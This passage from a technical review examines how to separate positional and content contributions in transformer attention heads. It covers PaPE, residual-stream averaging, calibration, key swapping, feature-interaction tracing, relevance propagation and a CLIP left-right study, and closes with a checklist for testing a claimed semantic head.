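The two methods perform almost equally at the training length. The gap on longer texts is partly due to the comparison using RoPE unchanged, since developers usually adjust it before applying it to longer texts.

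The prior has its own parameters, so adding up the sizes of a head's coefficients measures how strongly that head uses distance. The totals range from 0.14 to 3.99, and 287 of the 704 heads exceed 1, including 28 of the 32 heads in the first layer and 5 of the 32 in the last. Litman and Guo also report that the sine coefficients outweigh the cosine ones in 662 heads, which they call directional. In a causal model, however, every available token lies on the same side of the query. At the lowest frequency, the sine is nearly a straight line over 2,048 tokens, so a large sine coefficient may only mean a steady preference for near or distant tokens.

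These totals describe only the explicit prior. GOAT's content term could still learn its own positional preference in the deeper layers, so a head with a small total may still depend on position.

### PaPE: a positional term that depends on the query

Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026), in *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, designed PaPE for images, video and other visual data. In one dimension, with a single parabola and $\Delta$ for the key's offset from the query, the score is

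$$s_{ij} = a_i\,\Delta^2 + b_i\,\Delta + q_i\cdot k_j$$

The first term reduces attention with distance, the second favours a direction, and the third compares content. The actual model adds up 50 such parabolas. The network computes $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the query's token vector, and $a_i$ is always negative. With $a_i = -0.5$ and $b_i = -1$, the positional part peaks one place to the left. For another token in the same image, it could peak to the right or depend little on distance.

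The score still splits exactly into a positional and a semantic part, but the positional part isn't a prior in the strict sense because it changes with the query's content. Øhrstrøm and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing $a_i$ and $b_i$ with learned constants in a smaller model. Image classification accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.4% at the training resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, and from 69.8% to 64.0% at 1,024 by 1,024. A true prior therefore keeps most of the accuracy, and adapting it to the query helps mainly on images larger than those in training.

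The full-size PaPE model reached 74.9% at the highest resolution, compared with 64.4% for the next-best encoding and 42.3% for RoPE. Across eight datasets at their normal resolutions, it averaged 66.3, only one point above RoPE's 65.3.

To compare position and semantics across heads, the researchers write each attention weight as $P_{ij}Y_{ij}/\gamma_i$, where $P$ is the exponential of the positional terms, $Y$ that of the semantic term, and $\gamma_i$ the sum that normalizes the row. Each head's score $z$ is the average of

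$$\frac{P_{ij}-Y_{ij}}{\gamma_i}$$

over the keys that together receive 80% of each query's attention. A positive $z$ indicates a positional head and a negative one a semantic head. Most heads in the image classifier were fairly balanced. The clearest specialists, such as a positional head in layer 2 and a semantic one in layer 1, were in layers 1 to 5.

But $z$ depends on the constant that attention weights don't determine. For the "dog" and "farm" example, $z$ is -12.6, which indicates a strongly semantic head. Subtracting 6 from both content terms changes neither attention weight, yet $z$ becomes +42.5. PaPE's formula fixes the constant on the positional side, since both positional terms are zero at $\Delta = 0$. Nothing fixes it on the semantic side, so a component common to all keys can shift a head's $z$ without affecting its attention. The balance across heads is therefore only a rough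 guide.

Removing one part of the score and recomputing the softmax avoids this problem, because constants cancel in the softmax. The paper on the six-layer encoder did this for each head and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the attention weights changed. In the two-word example, the divergence is 1.66 when position is removed and 0.51 when content is removed, so position affects the weights more.

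By this measure, the encoder's heads were much more specialized than PaPE's appeared to be. Nine of its 36 heads relied mainly on semantic matching, while absolute position strongly affected the rest. No head relied mainly on the distance bias, which supported the semantic heads. In two heads of the last layer, the bias kept tokens from attending to themselves, so semantic matching could direct attention to similar tokens elsewhere in the text.

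## Estimating the positional part in trained models

In RoPE models, and in the deeper layers of any model, attention scores don't separate cleanly into position and content, so researchers have to estimate how much of a head's attention comes from position. They do this either by averaging over many texts or by changing one thing and observing how the attention responds.

### Averaging over texts

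The twentieth tokens of thousands of unrelated texts have little in common except their position. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use this to split the vectors at any layer. If $h_{c,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ in text $c$, then

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average of text $c$ minus $\mu$, and the residual is what remains.

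Take a single entry of the vector, two texts and two positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Text B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The position component is +2 at position 1 and -2 at position 2, and the text component is +1 for A and -1 for B. For text A at position 1, adding these to the overall mean of 2 gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The actual entry is 6, so the residual is 1. Moving from position 1 to position 2 lowers the entry by 6 in text A but only by 2 in text B. The position component captures the average drop of 4, and the residual captures how each text's drop differs from that average.

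To analyse a head, Song and Zhong merge the text component and the residual into one non-positional part. The attention score at every layer then expands into four terms, as it does for a first-layer head with position vectors. In GPT-2, the position-position term dominates in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the non-positional term dominates in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy. This fits the usual account of induction circuits.

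The size of the position component varies widely between models. The table gives its size relative to the full vectors on web text, averaged over layers. The ratio compares only the strongest direction in each set of vectors, so it isn't a percentage of the total.

| Model | Position encoding | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned position vectors | 0.84 |
| BERT | Learned position vectors | 0.78 |
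| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 0.14 |

RoPE and ALiBi don't change the residual stream itself, so averages of it miss both. Llama's figure therefore doesn't show that its heads hardly use position. The figure also varies with the text, from 0.07 on Wikipedia to 0.21 on computer code.

In GPT-2, where the method works best, the positional part of the score peaks at the current token for more than 80% of positions in over 43% of heads. The position components also change smoothly along the text, so nearby tokens get high scores too. Song and Zhong suggest that this is why so much attention is local. The smoothness seems to come from training on language. The ten lowest frequencies account for 99% of the pattern of similarities between positions in GPT-2, but only about half in a small transformer trained on addition.

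The main weakness is the residual. Song and Zhong say it isn't negligible and that they haven't studied it thoroughly. A label like "third in the list" would mostly end up there, because lists start at different points in different texts, so the label averages out. The method would then classify a head that attends to this label as non-positional. Song and Zhong also leave out the first token of every text because it distorts the measurements, so the results don't cover attention sinks.

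### The same split in image models

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to models that treat an image as a grid of patches. It averages each patch position over 5,000 images, and everything specific to an image counts as content. It then breaks the matrix that compares queries and keys into independent channels:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}$$

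A channel contributes to the score when the query's token vector has a component along $u_r$ and the key's token vector has one along $v_r$. Projecting the position and content parts of these vectors onto $u_r$ and $v_r$ gives the squared size, or "energy", of each kind of interaction.

The paper compares a supervised model, trained on labelled images, with DINOv2, which was trained without labels. In both, content-content interactions have the most energy, followed by content-position interactions. The content-position interactions have more energy in DINOv2 than in the supervised model in every layer. DINOv2's position components also preserve the two-dimensional grid at all depths, whereas the supervised model's grid collapses almost to a line by layer 5.

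The paper concludes that attention works primarily through content, but its energy measure may exaggerate content's role. If all the patches in a photo of a dog share a "dog" component, that component can add the same large amount to every score in a row. The measure counts this amount as content energy, although the softmax cancels it.

The check that content and position are properly separated is also weaker than it looks. A linear probe could predict a patch's position from the full vectors, but did no better than chance from the content part. But subtracting the position averages gives every position the same average vector. The best linear probe then assigns all positions equal probability, so the check was almost certain to pass. A nonlinear probe might still detect position, for instance if patches at the centre vary more between images than those at the edge.

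### Subtracting the attention that irrelevant text receives

Calibration, which needs only attention weights, measures how much attention each position in the prompt gets when it contains irrelevant text, then subtracts that from the attention on the real prompt. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) used calibration to counter the "lost in the middle" effect. It found that models give more attention to the beginning and end of the input regardless of relevance, and that correcting for this helps them locate relevant passages. In retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents supplied by a search, the method outperformed existing ones by up to 15 percentage points.

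Those gains show that the correction is useful, but it doesn't necessarily isolate content. Suppose a head's weights are a positional prior times a content factor, as in ALiBi. The prompt has three passages, and the middle one matches the question best:

| Passage | Weight with filler | Content factor | Weight with real text | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 4 | 0.67 | +0.17 | 1.33 |
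| Middle | 0.10 | 6 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 2.00 |
| Last | 0.40 | 1 | 0.13 | -0.27 | 0.33 |

Subtraction narrows the gap between the first two passages but still ranks the first one higher. Division recovers the content factors in the right proportions, 4 to 6 to 1, but it is exact only for a single head of this type. Neither correction is exact if the weights are averaged over many heads or the head uses RoPE.

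The choice of filler can also affect the measured curve, because no text is neutral. A head may attend to the first filler passage because of its words, or because no other passage is a better match. Comparing two or three unrelated fillers of the same length would show how much of the curve depends on the filler.

### Swapping a key at the same position

Holding position fixed tests the effect of content more directly. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B completes strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. One head in layer 14 tends to attend to that bracket.

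The researchers replaced the key of that opening bracket with a key from another string with a different type of opening bracket at the same position. Over 6,212 swaps, the average attention weight on the bracket fell from 0.183 to 0.063. RoPE rotates both keys by the same amount because they share a position, so the drop must come from what the keys contain.

This is good evidence that content affects the head's attention, but a key contains more than the bracket type. The two strings also differ in everything before that position, including how deeply the brackets are nested. Nesting depth is easy to detect, since a probe could recover most of it from layer 2 even before training. Swapping in a key with the same bracket type but a different depth would help separate the effects of type and depth.

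Pythia also allows a second test, because it rotates only 64 of the 256 entries in each query and key. Ji and colleagues recomputed the attention from each group of entries alone:

| Entries used | Cases where the matching bracket gets the most attention |
|---|---|
| All 256 | 17.57% |
| The 192 unrotated entries | 15.27% |
| The 64 rotated entries | 0.041% |

The unrotated entries alone preserve 87% of the head's success. A random choice among the text's 80 tokens would be right 1.25% of the time. The rotated entries do much worse than that, so they must consistently favour other tokens. They may still help in combination, since the full head does slightly better than the unrotated entries alone.

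However, the unrotated entries can still carry positional information from earlier layers. The label "bracket-matching head" also calls for some caution, since the head attends most to the matching bracket in fewer than a fifth of cases. The head does affect the model's answers, because accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from 61.4% when the researchers removed the part of its output that distinguishes between closing brackets.

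### Writing a score as products of features

Key swapping shows that something in the key matters, but not what. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method from Anthropic that tries to name it. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few directions called features. People can often give a feature a label, such as "first name". If the query's token has features $v_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and the key's token has features $v_b$ with strengths $g_b$, the attention score becomes

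$$\sqrt{d_h}\,s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, (W_Q v_a)\cdot(W_K v_b) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The largest products show which pairs of features raised or lowered the score.

One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The products suggest that the heads that fetch the name attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

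In another prompt, the model had to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". In both cases, changing a particular kind of content changed the output as predicted, which is better evidence than a list of large products.

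The method is less convincing for the earlier step in the Aunt Sally prompt, in which heads at "Sally" attend to "Aunt". The largest products pair "first name" in the query with "title before a name" in the key, which suggests a semantic rule. But "Aunt" is also the previous token, so an ordinary previous-token head would attend to it too. Kamath and colleagues say they ignored position here and leave it for later work. They also note that RoPE adds positional information that isn't in the residual stream. One could test the semantic explanation by recomputing the products with the rotation for a longer distance, such as five tokens. If the score drops sharply, the pair of features alone isn't enough to produce the attention.

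The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, so explaining a weight requires comparing the products for "Aunt" with those for the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues do this by hand because they have no automatic way to find which comparisons matter.

### Giving position a share of the credit

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output and passes credit back through the network, dividing each component's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Earlier versions for transformers gave all the credit to the tokens, but *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) also gives some to position.

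Where a model adds position vectors, each entry's credit $R$ is split between the position entry $p$ and the token entry $e$:

$$R_{\text{pos}} = \frac{p}{p+e}\,R, \qquad R_{\text{tok}} = \frac{e}{p+e}\,R$$

If the token contributes 3 and the position 1, a credit of 8 splits into 6 and 2. If they contribute 3 and -2, the same credit splits into 24 and -16. The final scores include only positive credit, so the total is no longer 8.

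The rule for RoPE is cruder. It gives the rotation at each position half the credit assigned to the rotated query and half the credit assigned to the rotated key, whatever the angle. Position therefore gets the same share from a pair of entries that barely rotates as from one that rotates quickly, and it gets half even at position 0, where the rotation changes nothing.

To test the method, Bakish and colleagues ranked tokens by their credit and measured how well the model's output held up when only the highest-ranked tokens were available. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

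| Credit used | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | Llama 3 8B, next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.559 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 0.374 | 0.557 |
| Both | 0.796 | 0.377 | 0.562 |

Combining position and tokens gives a small but consistent improvement. The researchers were also surprised that position alone does about as well as tokens alone, and they take this as a sign that position carries much of the signal. But in these RoPE models, the "position" credit is a fixed half of everything that passes through the queries and keys, including their content, so it could identify the important tokens even if their positions made no difference. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only whether the right tokens are ranked first.

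In image models, the combined method was about 4 points better on average at identifying patches the model could do without. But in half of the comparisons, it was slightly worse than the token-only version at identifying the patches whose removal does the most damage.

### When the positional part does the task

Researchers often estimate the positional part in order to remove it, but sometimes this also removes the computation they want to explain. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) provides a clear example. A CLIP-style model has one network for images and one for captions, and training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. In this study, the images were rows of ten pixels containing one or two numbered objects, with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19". The researchers trained the model on pairs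 drawn from up to 15 objects, then tested it on captioning pairs of five others.

The researchers analysed a model with a single layer, four heads and learned position vectors, but no feed-forward layers or LayerNorm, so the scores split exactly. The image's final vector comes from a special class token, which attends to the two objects. In one head, the class token attended mostly to the object on the right, whichever object it was, while the other three heads favoured the left.

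In the head that favours the right, the term that combines the query's content with the key's position rises steadily from left to right. Such a term can usually change with the current word, but here the query is always the same class token, so the term is the same for every image. That makes it part of a learned positional prior.

To see how this helps, suppose the head gives the right-hand object a weight of 0.7 and the left-hand one 0.3. Ignoring any position information in the values, the two possible arrangements of objects 17 and 19 give

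$$0.3\,v_{17} + 0.7\,v_{19} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7\,v_{17} + 0.3\,v_{19}$$

With equal weights, both arrangements would give the same output and the model couldn't tell them apart.

When the researchers removed this term from all four heads, accuracy on new pairs fell to nearly 0.5. The model could still tell which two objects were present but had to guess their order. Models that failed to generalize to new pairs had no left-to-right gradient. Removing position from the value vectors also reduced accuracy to 0.5, so the gradient isn't the whole mechanism. The researchers found the same gradient with images of 4 by 4 pixels, but it's still unknown whether large image models tell left from right this way.

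An attention map from this head might show a high weight on object 19 and suggest that the head detects 19s. A faithful explanation would be that the head attends to whatever is on the right. Calibration would make the problem worse because it would treat the gradient as a bias and subtract it.

### Checking one claimed semantic head

Suppose a head attends from "barks" to "dog", and someone claims on that basis that it links verbs to their subjects. The checks below start with the easiest, and each could provide evidence against the claim.

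1. Compare the head with simple rules on sentences that played no part in finding it. The rules should include the best fixed offset and "choose the nearest noun before the verb". If a rule finds the subject about as often as the head does, the head's accuracy is no evidence that it tracks grammar.

2. Check that the head is active on these sentences, by measuring its attention to the first token and the length of its output. If it gives 90% of its attention to a sink and adds almost nothing to the residual stream, the link to "dog" can't explain much, even if it is real.

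3. Change the distance and keep the words, as in "The dog by the gates barks". Permutation scores test the same thing more systematically. The claim fails if the attention moves to "gates" or stays at the old distance.

4. Keep the position and change the key. Replace the key at "dog" with keys from the same position in other sentences, some from subjects and some from other nouns. The claim predicts that attention will hold up with the subjects and fall with the other nouns. If it stays the same with both, the head isn't responding to the subject. If it falls equally with both, the head may be responding to the word "dog" or to some other detail of the sentence.

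5. Estimate the positional prior by running the model on random tokens and averaging the attention at each position and distance. If the subject's usual place gets nearly as much attention as it does in real sentences, position is enough to explain the pattern. Repeating the run with untrained weights then shows whether the prior is built in or learned.

6. Replace the head's attention on real sentences with the average from step 5, and measure the predictions that the link is supposed to help. If they don't change, the model doesn't need this head to find the subject. Other heads may be compensating, so it is worth repeating the test with their attention frozen. Then switch the head off completely. If that hurts the predictions although the averaged attention didn't, the head is useful to the model, but its usefulness doesn't depend on recognizing subjects.
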